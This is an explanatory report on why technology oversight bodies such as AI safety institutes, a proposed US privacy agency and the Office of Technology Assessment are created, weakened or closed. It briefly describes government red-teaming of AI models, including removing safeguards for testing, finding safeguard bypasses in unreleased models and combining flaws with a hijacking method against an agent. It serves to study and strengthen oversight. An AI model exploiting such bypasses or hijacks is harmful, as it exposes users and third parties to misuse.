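# Why technology oversight bodies fail to be created or survive, and what this means for AI safety institutes

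## What are technology oversight bodies, and what does an AI safety institute do?

A technology oversight body is a public body that assesses, investigates or regulates a technology and its effects. Governments set up such bodies because legislators and ministers rarely know enough about reactors, drugs or software to judge what the makers tell them. Representative George Miller told a congressional hearing in 1963 that "we are not scientists" and complained that Congress had to take a great deal on faith, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

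AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and develop methods for testing them, usually without power to block a model. Britain and the United States each founded one in 2023. The UK institute changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US institute, a unit of the Commerce Department, was also called the AI Safety Institute at first. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

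### Four jobs

Oversight covers four jobs. One is advising, which means studying a technology and telling decision-makers what it is likely to do. The Office of Technology Assessment did this for the US Congress until 1995. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, and its conclusions were not binding.

Evaluating means testing the product itself, as the UK institute does when it runs AI models through trials before and after their release.

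Accident investigators begin work after something has gone wrong. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board examines the wreckage, determines the probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot fine the airline or ground the fleet.

Regulating means setting binding rules and enforcing them. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

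One organization can do several of these jobs. An AI safety institute is mainly an evaluator, though it also gives some advice, and it has weaker legal powers than an accident investigator. The Transportation Safety Board can subpoena an airline's records, but an institute normally sees an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

### How an institute tests a model

An institute's work usually starts with an agreement with a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In May 2026 the US institute signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These let government staff test models before public release, continue testing afterward, and work in classified settings, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology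 (NIST). By then the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The UK's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

Developers often give testers versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. When a model refuses, testers can't tell whether it could have helped, so they turn off as many safeguards as they can when measuring what it can do. They leave them on when testing how well the safeguards work.

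The institute needs nobody's permission to run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The US institute downloaded the Chinese model GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on its own cloud servers.

The AI Safety Institute (2024) listed four testing methods:

- Automated question sets cover a lot of ground cheaply. Another AI model usually marks the answers, using a marking scheme that experts wrote.
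- Agent tests give the model software tools and a job with many steps, such as finding a file hidden in a target computer system.
- In red-teaming, specialists spend time with the model and try to get harmful help out of it.
- Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

The uplift study comes closest to measuring whether the model makes a would-be attacker more capable, which is what a government wants to know. But it is slow and hard to design, so no institute can run one for every danger.

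Because time is short before a launch, the UK institute has tried testing in stages. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a pilot scheme that starts with automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and write-up. A worrying result triggers another one to two weeks of manual probing. A large jump in capability leads to several weeks of expert red-teaming, perhaps with a human study. The scheme is weakest at the first stage, because if the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody orders the slower ones. The institute listed this as an open scientific question.

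CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of a finished evaluation. CAISI measured cyber capability with ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible milestones, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

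In the safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused on ten attack-building tasks without overtly malicious wording. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did, though the test scored only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct.

Two weeks later the British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a study of another Chinese model. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best US models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders and the test did not penalise the model for setting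 off alarms, so the result applies to small, weakly defended networks and may not apply to well-guarded ones. Scores also vary between evaluations. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was different this time, at 24%, presumably because the set-up differed.

Testing can lead directly to repairs. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how US testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when they combined them with a method for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an outsider control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. That summer, UK testers also sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses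 in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI benefits from showing that voluntary cooperation works, but it is unlikely to have invented flaws in its own product.

### Reports and standards

An institute shares its findings with the developer and other parts of government, and the public sees some of them. The UK institute publishes only a selection of results and keeps its detailed methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked which developers had given it early access to their latest models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on models under test. Outsiders therefore have no reliable way to tell which models went untested.

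Institutes also help write standards, meaning agreed good practice. CAISI, the US institute, asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its voluntary draft guidance on automated testing. A newer draft on how to measure uplift, also voluntary for companies, is open for comment until February 2027, according to NIST.

### What an institute normally cannot do

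An AI safety institute normally cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a launch, and it cannot certify a model as safe. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper, states that the institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. These limits are partly legal and partly scientific. Parliament could give the institute power to stop a launch, but no statute would make its tests good enough to support a safety certificate, and the institute considers the science too young for that.

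The House of Lords debated the UK institute's legal powers in June 2026. A peer in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their public launch. Some of these could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic went ahead with the release anyway, but did not say whether the company had fixed anything first. The minister confirmed the testing, did not respond to the complaint about the release, and did not offer the institute a power to delay launches. By then the US government had used export controls to make both models unavailable. It did so under existing trade law, not under the US institute's mandate, meaning the institute's duties and powers and the legal instrument that grants them.

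MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that in July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. The government has defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. It argues that developers respect its AI safety institute and so give it early access. This argument has some merit, since OpenAI gave UK testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and the written reasoning of its internal monitoring models, and a legislator would struggle to specify such access in advance. However, developers can withdraw access that they grant voluntarily.

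American law leaves a similar gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) noted that, as of June 2025, Congress had passed no law giving any agency broad regulatory authority over AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes a US institute that relies on voluntary agreements and standards and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The institute's lack of regulatory power may be part of its appeal to Congress. The legal analyst Thomas Leithauser told News From The States that "Congress likes NIST because NIST doesn't issue regulations".

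### How a US body comes to exist, and how it gets money

A US federal body can begin in three ways. Congress can pass a statute, as it did for the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. The president can sign an executive order, which is how the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology began in 1990. Or a cabinet secretary can set up a unit inside a department, using the department's existing powers and money.

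The US institute so far exists only by executive decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed its name and description in June 2025 simply by announcing the change, MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A later secretary could undo the change just as quickly, which is why some members of Congress want to write the institute into statute. Representative Jay Obernolte has announced a bill to do so, according to MeriTalk.

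Even a statute does not supply money. Congress normally acts in two steps, which Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, explains. An authorization is a law that establishes a body or program and may set a ceiling on its funding. An appropriation is a separate law, normally annual, that lets the body spend money from the Treasury. Here is an invented example of a body with the first and without the second:

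> The Quantum Safety Act creates a Quantum Safety Office and authorizes up to $20 million a year for it. The next appropriations act provides no money for the office, so it exists in law but has no staff.

If Congress left the office unfunded, an agency could not pay for the office's work with money meant for another purpose unless some other law allowed it. The office would still have its legal duties. Opponents of a body can therefore keep its funding out of the annual spending bill, which is easier than repealing its duties because repeal takes a new law.

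Congress can also appropriate money without an authorization. The requirement to authorize first comes from the rules of the House, where it dates from 1837, and the Senate, where it dates from 1850, not from the Constitution. A House member can object to an unauthorized item and have it struck out, but the House can waive the rule, and an unauthorized appropriation is valid once it becomes law. Under the House rule, an executive order counts as an authorization only if it derives from a statute. A unit that a president or secretary created can rely on its parent agency's general legal authority if that authority covers its work. Otherwise, House members can challenge its funding on the floor.

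### Six outcomes and three explanations

Some oversight bodies fail, in several different ways, and others do not. The table gives one main case for each outcome. It includes two bodies not yet introduced: the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents at chemical plants, and the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major computer intrusions.

| Outcome | Meaning | Main case |
|---|---|---|
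| Never created | Someone formally proposes the body, but no law or order establishes it | US federal privacy agency |
| Created but not funded | A law establishes the body and no money follows | Chemical Safety Board, 1990 to 1997 |
| Abolished | A working body closes, through repeal or the loss of all its money | Office of Technology Assessment |
| Hollowed out | The body still exists without its staff, members, money, publications or contested duties | Cyber Safety Review Board, from January 2025 |
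| Converted | The body goes on working, for a different purpose | The US institute |
| Survived | The body goes on doing its original job | The UK institute |

A stillborn body is one that has never begun work because it lacks the necessary law or funding. The Chemical Safety Board was stillborn until it opened in 1998.

Two of the placements are debatable. Congress never repealed the statute that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so the office still legally exists but has no funding. The US institute still tests models, so it could fairly be classed as "survived", but "converted" fits better because its mission now includes assessing foreign competitors and guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

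Three rival explanations might account for these outcomes. The first is industry capture, in which the industry itself steers the government away from the public interest. If this explanation is right, the bodies that could cost the industry the most should fare worst. The second is partisanship, in which each party blocks or closes the bodies the other creates. In that case, closures should follow changes of power. The third is jurisdictional conflict, in which committees, agencies or levels of government that already control part of a subject refuse to give it up, whatever the industry or the parties want.

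## Why has the United States never created a federal privacy agency?

A privacy agency, often called a data protection authority, is a public body whose main job is to oversee how organizations collect, keep and share information about people. Germany, France, Britain and Canada each have one. The United States has divided this work among offices with other main jobs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct, covers most companies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, oversees the files that federal agencies keep. A small independent body, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, reviews only counterterrorism programs.

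Members of Congress have proposed a dedicated agency many times since 1974. The first attempt got further than any later one.

### The bargain of 1974

In 1973, before any senator had proposed a privacy regulator, an influential advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare considered one and rejected it. The agency would have regulated or licensed every computerized system of personal data. The committee, led by the computer scientist Willis Ware, doubted that the public would support so large an agency, and thought licensing would be costly and might block useful computing. Its report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, instead proposed a code of fair information practice, under which nobody should keep secret files on people, and people should be able to see their own records, correct them and limit their reuse. The committee wanted Congress to write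 the code into law and let individuals sue. Privacy laws around the world still build on that code.

On May 1, 1974, Senator Sam Ervin, a North Carolina Democrat who had led the Senate's Watergate inquiry, introduced S. 3418, which would have set up a regulator called the Federal Privacy Board. The bill covered federal, state and local government and "any other organization maintaining an information system that includes personal information" (Schwartz, *Preemption and Privacy*). It would have let an organization send personal data abroad only if the person consented or the other country gave equivalent protection. On this point Ervin's first draft was stricter than the European Union's 1995 directive, which required only "adequate" protection.

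The Senate committee soon cut private companies out of the bill. It reported that it had lacked the time and staff to investigate abuses in the private sector. Priscilla Regan adds in her history *Legislating Privacy* (1995) that supporters of a wider law had little concrete evidence of such abuses. Many members also believed that the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 had already dealt with the worst abuses. Companies had obvious reasons to welcome the cut, but the committee's explanation is believable, since hardly anyone had examined private databases by then.

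The board survived in reduced form as a five-member Privacy Protection Commission that would mainly monitor federal agencies. It could investigate them, demand evidence and report its objections to Congress, but not order an agency to stop. The Senate passed this version 74 to 9 on November 21, 1974. The House passed its own privacy bill, which did not include a commission, 353 to 1 the same day.

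President Gerald Ford had already opposed a separate privacy commission, saying in October that it would define privacy in its own terms and second-guess both citizens and agencies. He preferred to make each agency answer for its own legal duties and to let individuals enforce their rights in court, which was close to what the Ware committee had recommended.

Ervin was about to retire, and any bill not passed by the end of the session would have to be reintroduced without him. Committees from the two chambers settled the differences between their bills in a few weeks, without a formal conference. Ford signed the result, the Privacy Act, on December 31, 1974. It set rules for federal agencies' records and required OMB to write guidelines and oversee compliance. It replaced the proposed permanent commission with a Privacy Protection Study Commission, which had seven members and about two years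 to report.

OMB was a weak choice to check the agencies because it works for the president, who also runs them, and because its staff also have to produce a budget every year.

By the time of this bargain, the bill barely affected business, so industry had little reason to oppose the commission. The executive branch opposed it because the commission would have investigated its agencies. Industry capture therefore explains little of the 1974 defeat, though it may have helped narrow the bill earlier.

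### A temporary commission recommends a permanent one

The Study Commission published *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* in July 1977, with 162 recommendations on banks, insurers, employers, hospitals and government. One was to create a permanent independent body, such as a Federal Privacy Board. It would monitor how well privacy laws worked, do research, advise the president and Congress, and issue interpretations of the Privacy Act that federal agencies would have to follow. It would not regulate companies. For business, the commission recommended industry-specific laws combined with voluntary measures.

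Ware, the commission's vice-chairman, had rejected a licensing agency four years earlier. He now endorsed a permanent board, though one far smaller than that agency would have been.

President Jimmy Carter's administration studied the report and in April 1979 sent Congress proposals for particular kinds of records, but left out the board. OMB would continue to oversee the Privacy Act, and a telecommunications office in the Commerce Department would lead on policy for business. Congress had already passed a law on government access to bank records in 1978. In 1980 the House voted down a bill on medical records, and the effort gradually ended.

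Timing probably mattered more than partisanship. The outrage over Watergate had faded, Ervin had left the Senate, and the Study Commission had closed on schedule in 1977, so nobody in government had the job of pressing for its recommendations. Partisanship is a poor explanation because Carter, a Democrat whose party controlled both chambers, showed no more interest in a board than Ford had.

### The later proposals

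| Years | Proposed body | Main powers | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Privacy Protection Commission (Ervin) | Investigate federal agencies and report | Passed the Senate; a temporary study commission replaced it |
| 1980s to 1991 | Data Protection Board (English, Wise) | Monitor and advise | No floor vote |
| 1993 | Privacy Protection Commission (Simon) | Mainly advisory | No floor vote |
| 2019 to 2026 | Digital Privacy Agency (Eshoo, Lofgren) | Write rules, investigate and fine companies | Three bills expired; the fourth is pending |
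| 2020 and 2021 | Data Protection Agency (Gillibrand) | Write and enforce rules, review mergers | No floor vote |
| 2021 | Privacy bureau inside the FTC | Existing FTC powers, with $500 million | Passed the House, not the Senate |
| 2022 and 2024 | New FTC bureau, under a comprehensive privacy law | Enforce new national rules | No floor vote |

Representatives Glenn English and Bob Wise and Senator Paul Simon, all Democrats, proposed small boards of the kind the Study Commission had wanted. The boards would have overseen the Privacy Act, advised Congress and given foreign privacy commissioners an American counterpart. None could have punished a company, so few companies were alarmed by them. If the strength of the proposed regulator had been the main obstacle, these proposals should have done better than they did. But few people had a reason to campaign for such a weak board.

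The next generation of bills took the opposite approach. In November 2019, Representatives Anna Eshoo and Zoe Lofgren, who represented Silicon Valley, introduced the Online Privacy Act. The bill's full title named the Digital Privacy Agency as its enforcer (LegiScan, *Online Privacy Act of 2019*, 2019). The agency would have had up to 1,600 employees and could have imposed penalties up to the FTC's maximum, then $42,530 per incident, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Two Silicon Valley Congresswomen Propose a New Federal Agency* (Price, 2019). The 2021 version added an office of civil rights and let state privacy regulators share in enforcement (IAPP, *Lawmakers reintroduce Online Privacy Act*, 2021).

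Lofgren introduced the bill again in March 2026, after Eshoo had left Congress. It would create an independent agency led by a director whom the president appoints to a six-year term with the Senate's consent (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026). The director could issue regulations, subpoena witnesses and send testimony to Congress without clearing it with the White House. The agency would take over the FTC's privacy powers and privacy staff. The bill authorizes $550 million a year for 2026 through 2030, more than the entire FTC received in 2024 (about $426 million).

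The Online Privacy Act's size and ambition have not helped it pass either. According to MeriTalk's *Lofgren Takes Fourth Shot at Sweeping Data Privacy Bill*, the first three versions stalled in House committees without a vote or a markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and decides whether to send it on. The fourth went to three committees at once: Energy and Commerce, Judiciary, and Science, Space, and Technology, according to govinfo's *Online Privacy Act of 2026* (2026). It expires on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

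Neither party passed the bill when it controlled the House. The 2019 and 2021 versions died under Democrats, the sponsors' own party, and the 2023 version died under Republicans.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced a Data Protection Act in 2020 and a stronger version in June 2021. Her agency would have taken over the FTC's privacy enforcement and reviewed mergers that transferred data on 50,000 or more users, according to IAPP's *Gillibrand reintroduces Data Protection Act* (2021). She wanted an agency "whose sole job is to protect data and privacy", according to a statement from her office. She also argued that the United States was the only member of the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies, without such an agency, as Newsday's *Gillibrand seeks creation of agency to protect Americans' online privacy* reported. She was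 nearly right, but Chile, another member, did not pass the law creating its agency until 2024.

In 2021, House Democrats tried to fund a new privacy bureau inside the FTC rather than create a separate agency. They included $1 billion for it in the spending package known as Build Back Better. The House passed the package in November with the sum cut to $500 million, but it stalled in the Senate, and the smaller law that Congress passed in 2022 left the bureau out. The package used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate and whose rules make it hard to create new privacy rights or regulatory powers. Even if the package had become law, the FTC would have had more money but much the same legal authority.

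### The bills of 2022 and 2024, and the position in late 2026

Neither of the two most serious recent attempts at a national privacy law proposed a separate agency. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would instead have created a bureau at the FTC as its main enforcer. It would also have limited what data companies could collect, banned targeted advertising to minors and let individuals sue. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it.

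Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, was a major obstacle to federal privacy bills. A privacy lawyer interviewed in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) attributed the failure of some of these bills to lawmakers from California and other states who wanted to keep their existing laws. California already had a strong privacy law and its own privacy agency, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, said the federal bill did not guarantee the same protection. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the bill's enforcement provisions were too weak.

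Cantwell then wrote her own bill with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee. Their American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 again relied on the FTC but went further than the 2022 bill in overriding state laws. According to Egri-Thomas, in *Who's Protecting Your Personal Data?*, it did not expressly preserve certain state privacy laws that the earlier bill would have kept. The House committee called off a planned vote in June 2024 after Republican leaders objected, and the bill was still in committee when the session ended.

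One bill failed despite almost unanimous support in committee. Another failed even though the leaders of two key committees, from opposite parties, had written it together. Neither bill would have created an agency, but leaving one out did not settle the main dispute, which was over how much power the states should keep.

In April 2026 House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, developed by a group that a House committee chairman had set up in February 2025 (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, *SECURE Data Act*, 2026). It would let people delete their data and opt out of its sale, and it would override all state laws on the matters it covers. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it, and individuals could not sue. Members split largely by party at a hearing in June (Roll Call, *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing*, 2026). Republicans said companies could not cope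 with differing laws in 22 states, and Democrats said the bill would wipe out stronger state protections.

By September, one expert told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive law before the end of the year was "vanishingly small" and that no bipartisan bill had real momentum. Federal privacy rules, if any, were most likely to pass as part of a children's online safety bill, to which House negotiators had added provisions on privacy and data brokers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). The House passed the bill in June, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) described a competing measure in the Senate.

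### What the existing offices did and did not deliver

The FTC became the closest thing to a national privacy regulator partly by accident and partly through its own efforts to fill the gap, according to *The Redesign of the U.S. Privacy Policy Institutional Framework* by Kovacic (2020), who chaired the commission in 2008 and 2009. The FTC's main tool is a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". If a company promises not to sell customers' data and then sells it, the commission can bring a case for deception.

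This has produced real enforcement, including a $5 billion penalty that Facebook paid in 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy settlement with the commission. Most cases end in settlements, and according to Egri-Thomas, other companies study these to learn what to avoid, so they work rather like court precedents. The commission has done best where Congress gave it a specific job. A 1994 law on telemarketing let it ban "abusive" calls, and in 2003 it used that power to set up the National Do Not Call Registry. Kovacic points out that the registry rests on a broad idea of harm, in which an irritating intrusion into the home is enough, even if nobody can be shown to have lost money.

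No equivalent law covers online privacy, where the commission mostly holds companies to their own policies. It therefore has little to enforce against a company whose policy promises little. Under its general power, the commission usually cannot fine a company for a first offense. It also has no authority over banks, many nonprofit organizations or the common-carrier services of telephone companies. In 2019 its chairman told Congress that about 40 employees worked on privacy and data security. Britain's privacy regulator had about 500 staff at the time, for a country with a fifth of the population. The British office also oversees public bodies and handles freedom of information, but those duties explain only part of the difference.

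Experts disagree about the remedy. Kovacic considered moving the FTC's privacy staff into a new institution but concluded that Congress should instead close the gaps in the commission's jurisdiction and give it more money. The Knight Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* argues that the limits on the FTC's powers have always been political, and that a bill naming the commission as regulator without lifting those limits accepts them. It also warns that a new agency would disappoint if Congress gave it the same tools, such as consent forms and case-by-case lawsuits. The record of the past fifty years suggests that Kovacic's plan would be easier to pass than a new agency, but Congress has passed neither.

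With no specialist federal regulator to write binding privacy rules, the United States has relied partly on voluntary standards. NIST, the standards agency that houses the US AI institute, published a Privacy Framework in 2020 after companies including IBM asked for one. Although voluntary, it now has legal force in Tennessee, where a company accused of breaking the state's privacy law can defend itself by showing that it followed the framework. Egri-Thomas objects that NIST wrote the document mainly around industry's needs and that it neglects wider social harms.

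The FTC is not responsible for the government's own files, which the 1974 commission would have monitored. OMB has been a passive overseer. In 2003 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that agencies complied unevenly with the Privacy Act and called on OMB to take the lead in improving compliance.

A harder test came in 2025, when staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit of the Trump administration, gained access to records at the Social Security Administration, the Internal Revenue Service and other agencies. Because the president's own unit wanted the data, an overseer inside the president's office was badly placed to object. Critics had to rely on lawsuits, and the Privacy Act limits what a court can order. On December 3, 2026, Representative April McClain Delaney, a Democrat, introduced a bill to let courts halt improper data sharing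 and to restore reports to Congress. *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (Office of Rep. April McClain Delaney, 2026) lists no new agency in its summary of the bill. Even after DOGE gained access to the records, and with Lofgren among the cosponsors, the bill relied on the approach Ford had favored in 1974 of giving agencies clearer duties and people better remedies in court.

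A permanent commission might not have stopped DOGE. Ervin's version could only investigate and report, and a president could have ignored it. But the commission could have demanded documents and told Congress early what was happening.

### Why European countries created regulators

Computers were spreading in Europe at the same time, and most governments there did create privacy regulators. The German state of Hesse passed the world's first comprehensive data protection law in 1970. West Germany passed a national law in 1977 and France did so in 1978, and each country created an independent official or commission to supervise its law.

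One explanation is cultural. The legal scholar James Whitman has argued that Europeans see privacy as a matter of dignity, while Americans see it as freedom from the state. Schwartz doubts that culture explains the choice of regulator. He also rejects the idea that a federal system rules out a broad privacy law, since Germany and Canada are both federations and have one. He attributes the difference to early decisions that later ones built on. In the 1970s, American legislators wanted proof of harm before they regulated, while European legislators were willing to act on a risk of harm.

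Colin Bennett, in *Regulating Privacy* (1992), compared Sweden, West Germany, Britain and the United States. He found that they agreed on much the same principles but chose different ways to enforce them, largely because of their existing institutions. Abraham Newman, in *Protectors of Privacy* (2008), gives more weight to luck and to the structure of industry. In France, the government had nationalized many of the affected companies, and large national banks already had enough information on their customers that they didn't need to trade it, so these businesses had little reason to resist regulation. In Germany, a favorable line-up of politicians in the late 1970s cleared the main obstacles, but in the United States more people can block a bill.

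According to Robert Gellman's article *Fragmented, Incomplete, and Discontinuous* (1993), successive administrations assigned responsibility for privacy to offices that did not want it, and each new effort began almost from nothing. Gellman worked for the House subcommittee that oversaw the Privacy Act and promoted the English and Wise boards, so he knew the history first-hand and had a stake in it. Regan focuses on how each side argued. Supporters presented privacy as an individual right, a vague benefit spread over everyone, and lost to organized groups that pointed to concrete costs to government and business.

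These accounts conflict on whether there was enough demand for a regulator. Regan's account implies that demand was too weak for an easier legislative process to have changed much, while Newman's implies that demand was sufficient and the process blocked it. The votes of 1974 support Newman, because a commission won 74 votes in the Senate and failed because the House and the president did not want it. Regan's account better fits the period after 1977, when the agency bills died without anyone needing to vote them down.

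Newman also found that regulators worked to spread their own model. By the 1980s, Europe's national commissioners were pressing for common rules, partly because companies could avoid a strict national law by moving data to a laxer country. Their work helped produce the 1995 data protection directive. European pressure had earlier led even Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain, which generally opposed regulation, to pass a data protection law. Washington had no commissioner whose job or budget depended on privacy protection, and the campaign there relied on individual members of Congress, who retired or moved on.

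Europe put pressure on the United States as well. When European officials asked who would protect their citizens' data held in the United States, the FTC promised to enforce companies' pledges. Kovacic recalls signing one such assurance as the commission's general counsel. It covered employee data, although he considers it debatable whether the law reached that far. The assurances allowed the data to keep flowing and spared Congress from creating the kind of authority that Europeans expected.

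None of the three explanations accounts for the whole half-century. Partisanship explains the least before 2026, because a Republican president blocked the first commission, a Democratic one declined to revive it, and Democratic majorities let later bills die. Industry had more influence over the contents of privacy law. From about 2005, Microsoft, Google, Intel and other large companies asked for a national law, but only one that overrode state laws, and Schwartz judged that they might be able to block anything else. That helps explain the recent deadlock, but not the 1974 defeat.

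Jurisdictional conflict has grown over time because other bodies now have more to lose from a new agency. Ervin's commission would have displaced almost no existing body. A sponsor in 2026 has to take powers and staff from the FTC, satisfy three House committees, and persuade 22 states to accept a competing federal regulator or a federal override of their laws.

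## Why did Congress close the Office of Technology Assessment, and why has it not reopened?

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and it advised members for more than twenty years, unlike the privacy commission of 1974, which never opened. In June 1995 the House voted to keep a smaller version of the office, but it closed three months later.

Congress set up the office partly because members distrusted what President Nixon's administration told them. Executive agencies made most proposals for new technology and often employed the experts who testified about them. In a 1972 debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned", according to the Congressional Research Service's history of the office.

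### How the office worked

A board of six senators and six representatives governed the office, with three from each party in each chamber. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate every two years. The board chose the director for a term of up to six years and could dismiss the director early.

A study normally began when the chair of a congressional committee asked for one, sometimes on behalf of the committee's minority. The board, or the director after consulting the board, could also start a study. Ordinary members of Congress had no right to request one.

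The office had up to 143 permanent staff. It gave each study to a small team from several disciplines, which hired contractors and consulted a panel of outside experts and interested groups. Contractors wrote most of the reports at first, but congressional staff found them too technical, so the office's own staff took over the writing, former assistant director Peter Blair said in an interview with Statecraft, *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*. Outside experts reviewed the drafts. The office then released each report to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*.

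A full assessment took 18 months to two years. Representative Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, said in a farewell tribute in the Congressional Record (1995) that the office had 30 to 60 projects in progress at a time and published up to 55 reports a year.

After its first assessment, the office stopped recommending policies. It instead set out several options and their likely consequences, and left the choice to Congress. The office did some of its most useful work after publishing a report. When Congress was rewriting the Clean Air Act in the late 1980s, committee staff from both parties asked the office's analysts to work out how particular provisions would affect individual states.

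### The missile-defense studies

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to defend against Soviet nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. The House Armed Services Committee, chaired by a Democrat, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by a Republican, asked the office to assess the technology.

Before the full assessment, the office hired Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, to write a background paper on lasers and other beam weapons. Carter concluded in 1984 that a near-perfect defense was so unlikely that neither the public nor the government should count on one.

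Experts from the missile-defense program and Los Alamos National Laboratory disputed the technical work in Carter's paper. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the office's staff of trying to discredit the program and accused Carter of disclosing highly sensitive information. The office's director, John Gibbons, asked three outside analysts to review the paper. They praised it and advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage described all three as unsympathetic to missile defense.

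Heritage's criticism of the office's procedures was better founded. It thought the office's quality controls were generally as careful as those of other congressional agencies, but it worried about papers that the board had neither requested nor reviewed, and singled out Carter's. The office relied on its bipartisan board to protect it against charges of bias, and these papers lacked that protection.

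The full assessment followed in 1985. Congress then ordered another study, and in its 1988 report the office warned that the shield's software might fail catastrophically in its first real battle. That year, Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, called the office's work on missile defense "both pernicious and distorted."

Many Republicans remembered the dispute, but the office kept its funding at the time. Republicans controlled the Senate until January 1987 and continued to fund the office. Its budget, adjusted for inflation, peaked in 1992.

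### How Congress closed the office

In November 1994, Republicans won both chambers for the first time in forty years, and they promised to shrink Congress along with the rest of the government. Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion that Congress spent on itself and its agencies, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter item *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995). The Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million, and Senate Republicans had agreed to eliminate it. House leaders appointed no one to its board in 1995, so only the senators remained on it.

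The spending bill that reached the House floor in June had no money for the office. Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, proposed to restore the funding. Houghton offered a cheaper version that would give the office $15 million and move it into the Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress.

AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reports that on June 21 the House chose Houghton's version over Fazio's by 228 votes to 201, then rejected the amended proposal by 214 to 213. Democrats protested that Republican leaders had ignored two members who were trying to vote. The leaders agreed to cancel the result, and the next day the House approved the proposal by 220 to 204.

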